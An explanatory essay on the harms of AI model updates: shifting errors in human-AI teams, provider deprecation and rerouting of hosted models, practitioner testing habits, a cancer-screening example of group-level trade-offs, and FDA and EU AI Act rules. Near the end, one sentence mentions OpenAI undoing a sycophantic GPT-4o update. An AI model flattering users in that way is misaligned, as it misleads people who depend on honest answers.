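The company that releases an update gets most of the benefit of higher accuracy, but a regression usually harms other people. A doctor may trust the new version on cases where it has become unreliable. A firm that built a product on the model may find that it behaves differently. Few of these people see the test results or have any say in the release.

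### Errors that move under human users

People who work with a model every day learn where it goes wrong and check those answers more carefully. If an update moves the errors, this knowledge misleads them. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with people who used an AI system's advice to make decisions about objects of different colours, shapes and sizes. The system gave wrong advice about a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, which the workers could learn from experience. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate version. For some workers, the new version was wrong about only some of the objects the old version got wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it was wrong about objects that the old version had handled correctly.

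*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter companion paper, reports that the first kind of update improved the joint performance of worker and system, while the second kind made it worse even though the system itself had become more accurate. The update disrupted performance, which later stabilised.

For example, suppose a worker sees 100 objects, and the system is wrong about all 20 blue squares and right about everything else. The worker knows this, judges the blue squares correctly without its advice, and makes no mistakes. The new version is right about blue squares but wrong about 15 red circles. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the worker still ignores its advice on blue squares and accepts it on red circles, so joint accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. If the new version had instead been wrong only about 15 of the blue squares, its accuracy would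 also have been 85%, but the worker would still have made no mistakes.

The workers found errors easier to learn when they depended on few conditions and occurred every time those conditions were met. A large network's mistakes seldom follow such a simple rule, so a doctor may have only a rough idea of them and lose less useful knowledge when an update changes them. But the doctor would also take longer to learn the new mistakes. If a new model misreads one in 200 scans of a certain kind, a doctor who reads ten such scans a day will wait about 20 working days, on average, for the first mistake, and may not recognise it.

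Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary retraining did not preserve compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They addressed this by adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss, much as positive-congruent training later did. A heavier penalty tends to reduce accuracy, and *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user. This makes sense if users see different cases, since a pediatrician is unaffected when errors shift among elderly patients. But a hospital would then have several models to test instead of one.

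An easier measure is to tell users which kinds of input the new version performs worse on. The company can do this only if it has compared the two versions input by input.

### When the provider changes the model

Many firms build products on a model that another company hosts and can replace. The usual protection is version pinning, in which the firm requests an exact version by name, often one with a date in it, instead of a general name that the provider can point at a newer model. How long a pinned version stays available depends on the provider.

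OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter period, and a developer complained on its community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

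Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum of 60 days' notice before a model is retired. Claude Opus 4.5 had exactly 60 days, from notice on 23 November 2026 to retirement on 22 January 2027. Requests for a model fail with an error after it is retired. Cloud companies that run Claude models on their own platforms set their own retirement dates.

Even a request for a specific Google model can go to a different one. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it first mentioned the change in its release notes that same day. A firm that requested 3.7 by name therefore got a different model after eight weeks without changing anything. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after that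 model's release.

Rerouting keeps a product running, which is probably what the owner of a recipe app wants. For a product that helps doctors choose a dose, an error message is safer. The hospital notices an outage at once and can fall back on its doctors, but it may not notice for months that the advice has changed.

Sixty days is enough time to run a fixed set of tests on both versions if the firm already has one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost. The firm should also store the old model's answers, because it can't produce them after the retirement date. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again eventually.

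Even with both models available, the firm may be unable to repeat its old test exactly. For example, Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the latest version of its interface, so a firm that tested at a fixed temperature can't use the same setting there.

Firms that fine-tuned a hosted model face a harder problem. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers of its self-serve fine-tuning service will be unable to start new training. These firms will have to get the same behaviour from the replacement by other means, such as longer instructions, and test it from the beginning. A firm can prevent outside changes by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

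### What practitioners test

Developers know about these regressions. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields. It lists regression faults among the main difficulties of testing a system that keeps changing, along with collecting test data and differences between a model's results in testing and in live use. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* also names two major problems in running tests, which are falling model performance and the way components affect one another.

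In their comparison of repair methods, You et al. give one reason for these developers' distrust. Some methods had used part of the test data to make the repair, which can inflate their test scores.

Practitioners' priorities differ sharply between properties. For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 practitioners at 15 companies to rate nine qualities from 1 to 5. All 15 rated correctness 4 or 5, and 12 rated robustness that high, which in this study includes safety and security, but ten rated fairness only 1 or 2.

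The low ratings for fairness may not reflect neglect, because several interviewees work on tasks such as finding bugs in code, where no group of people is obviously at risk of unequal treatment. Those who face legal risk answered differently. One who works on financial fraud rated fairness 5 and said that the company could be sued if women got lower credit scores than men with similar finances. In a follow-up survey of 50 practitioners, respondents broadly agreed that fairness becomes a priority because of compliance. The interviewees came from the researchers' contacts and referrals, so the proportions may not hold across the industry.

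Interviewees also described routines that could let a regression reach users. Four retrain on a schedule or after collecting a certain amount of new data, because they find it hard to detect when the world has changed. One retrains after finding 50 good examples of fake documents, and another updates a recommendation system every week. Some try a new version on fewer than 5% of users and withdraw it if business results are poor. This catches an update that drives customers away, but it might miss a rise in wrongful refusals for a small group, because sales could stay the same or even improve.

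Speed can also matter more than correctness. One interviewee reported that more than 30% of users give up when a search takes longer than a second. Several interviewees therefore compress their models to meet limits on time and cost, but compression can change many answers even when accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues recommend compression for efficiency without discussing those changes.

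### Accepting a loss for a gain

Suppose a cancer screening programme has a model that catches 80% of cancers in two groups of patients, and an update changes the figures as follows:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per year | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Missed by the old model | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Missed by the new model | 300 | 55 | 355 |

One way to decide whether to release the update is to add up its benefits and harms. On that basis the programme should release it, because it finds 85 more cancers a year. The other way is to require a minimum result for every group, whatever the gains elsewhere. If the model must catch at least 75% of cancers in each group, the update fails, because it catches only 72.5% in the smaller group.

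The best objection to the floor is that it also harms people. Blocking the update protects 15 patients a year but misses cancers in 100 others that the new model would have found. The harm to those 100 matters just as much, although they will never be told that a better model was available. A floor can also make the decision depend on very few patients. In a group with 200 cancers, two patients make the difference between passing at 75.5% and failing at 74.5%.

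The best objection to adding up gains and losses is that a large group's gain can outweigh almost any harm to a small one. The update would still pass if it missed 139 of the smaller group's 200 cancers. The patients who lose get nothing in return, and they did not agree to the exchange. A defender of adding up can count each cancer missed in the smaller group more heavily, but the answer then depends on the weight. The update passes with a weight of six, because 15 × 6 is less than 100, but fails with a weight of seven.

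Combining the two is more defensible than using either alone. The programme can set a floor at the level below which people would be better off without the model, and weigh benefits and harms above it. If doctors working unaided catch 75% of cancers in the smaller group, a model that catches 72.5% makes those patients worse off than having no model, and a gain for other patients is a poor reason to impose that on them. But the programme could accept a fall from 80% to 78% if the gain were large enough, provided it had looked for a version without the loss.

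Often there is such a version. Running both models and acting on a warning from either, as with the malware detectors, would catch at least 85% of cancers in the larger group and at least 80% in the smaller one, but it would also lead to more unnecessary scans.

The floor helps less when the old model is already below it, because keeping that model also breaks the rule. The choice is then between withdrawing both models and using the less harmful one. A rule that blocks only new versions would leave the old model's faults in place just because that model was deployed first.

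Delay also does harm. With the figures in the table, two more months of testing would mean about 14 more missed cancers than releasing the update now. The delay is justified if there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests will reveal a fault that would have caused 300 further misses, since testing would then prevent 30 misses on average. If the chance is one in 50, testing would prevent only six on average, and the programme should release the update while it continues testing. The estimates will be rough, but leaving out the harm from delay amounts to assuming that the old model does no harm.

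An early release is easier to justify when the team can undo it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A firm can't do this if its provider has retired the old model, and restoring the old weights doesn't reverse a missed diagnosis.

### US rules for medical devices

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process suits occasional hardware redesigns better than models retrained every few months. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the maker can carry out the changes described in the plan without a new application.

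FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that such a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with criteria that it must meet. The third assesses benefits and risks. It also compares the changed device with the original, for each change separately and for all of them together, which keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed.

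The plan also fixes the tolerances before anyone has seen the results. But it catches a loss that leaves accuracy intact only if its criteria measure that loss. Suppose a plan requires a lung scan model to find 90% of the 1,000 tumours in a test set, 50 of which come from one hospital's older scanner. An update finds ten fewer tumours on the older scanner's images and ten more elsewhere. It still finds 90% overall, so it meets the plan's criteria, although its rate on the older scanner may have fallen from 90% to 70%. A separate minimum for each type of scanner would have blocked the update.

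The FDA can ask for such a minimum when it reviews the plan, and in its guidance it stresses data that represent the patients who will use the device. The procedure therefore gives a regulator a good opportunity to prevent these regressions, but only the ones someone anticipates when the maker writes the plan.

### The EU AI Act

An update that keeps accuracy but loses robustness can, on paper, violate the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which requires both of high-risk systems. Under Article 15, these systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Other provisions require providers to examine their data for bias and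 to document how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant for.

A system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after it goes on sale. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial, which is similar to the American plans.

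The definition works poorly for regressions that an accuracy test misses, because a provider has to know that an update has affected compliance before it can recognise the update as a substantial modification. It won't know about a loss of robustness that it never measured. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so an outside body might not find the loss either. The Act also sets no number for an "appropriate" level, so a fall in robust accuracy from 60% to 55% might exceed the provider's own tolerance and still be lawful.

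These duties may also not apply to a product yet, even if their original start date has passed. The Act as adopted in 2024 set that date at 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

If a lender builds a credit-scoring system on another company's hosted model and puts it into service under its own name, the lender is the provider of the high-risk system and has to keep it compliant. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component gives the provider the information and technical access it needs for this. If the supplier reroutes requests to a new model on the day it announces the change, the lender has no time to test it. The agreement should therefore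 include a notice period long enough for the lender to run its tests, and a right to keep the old version until they are finished.
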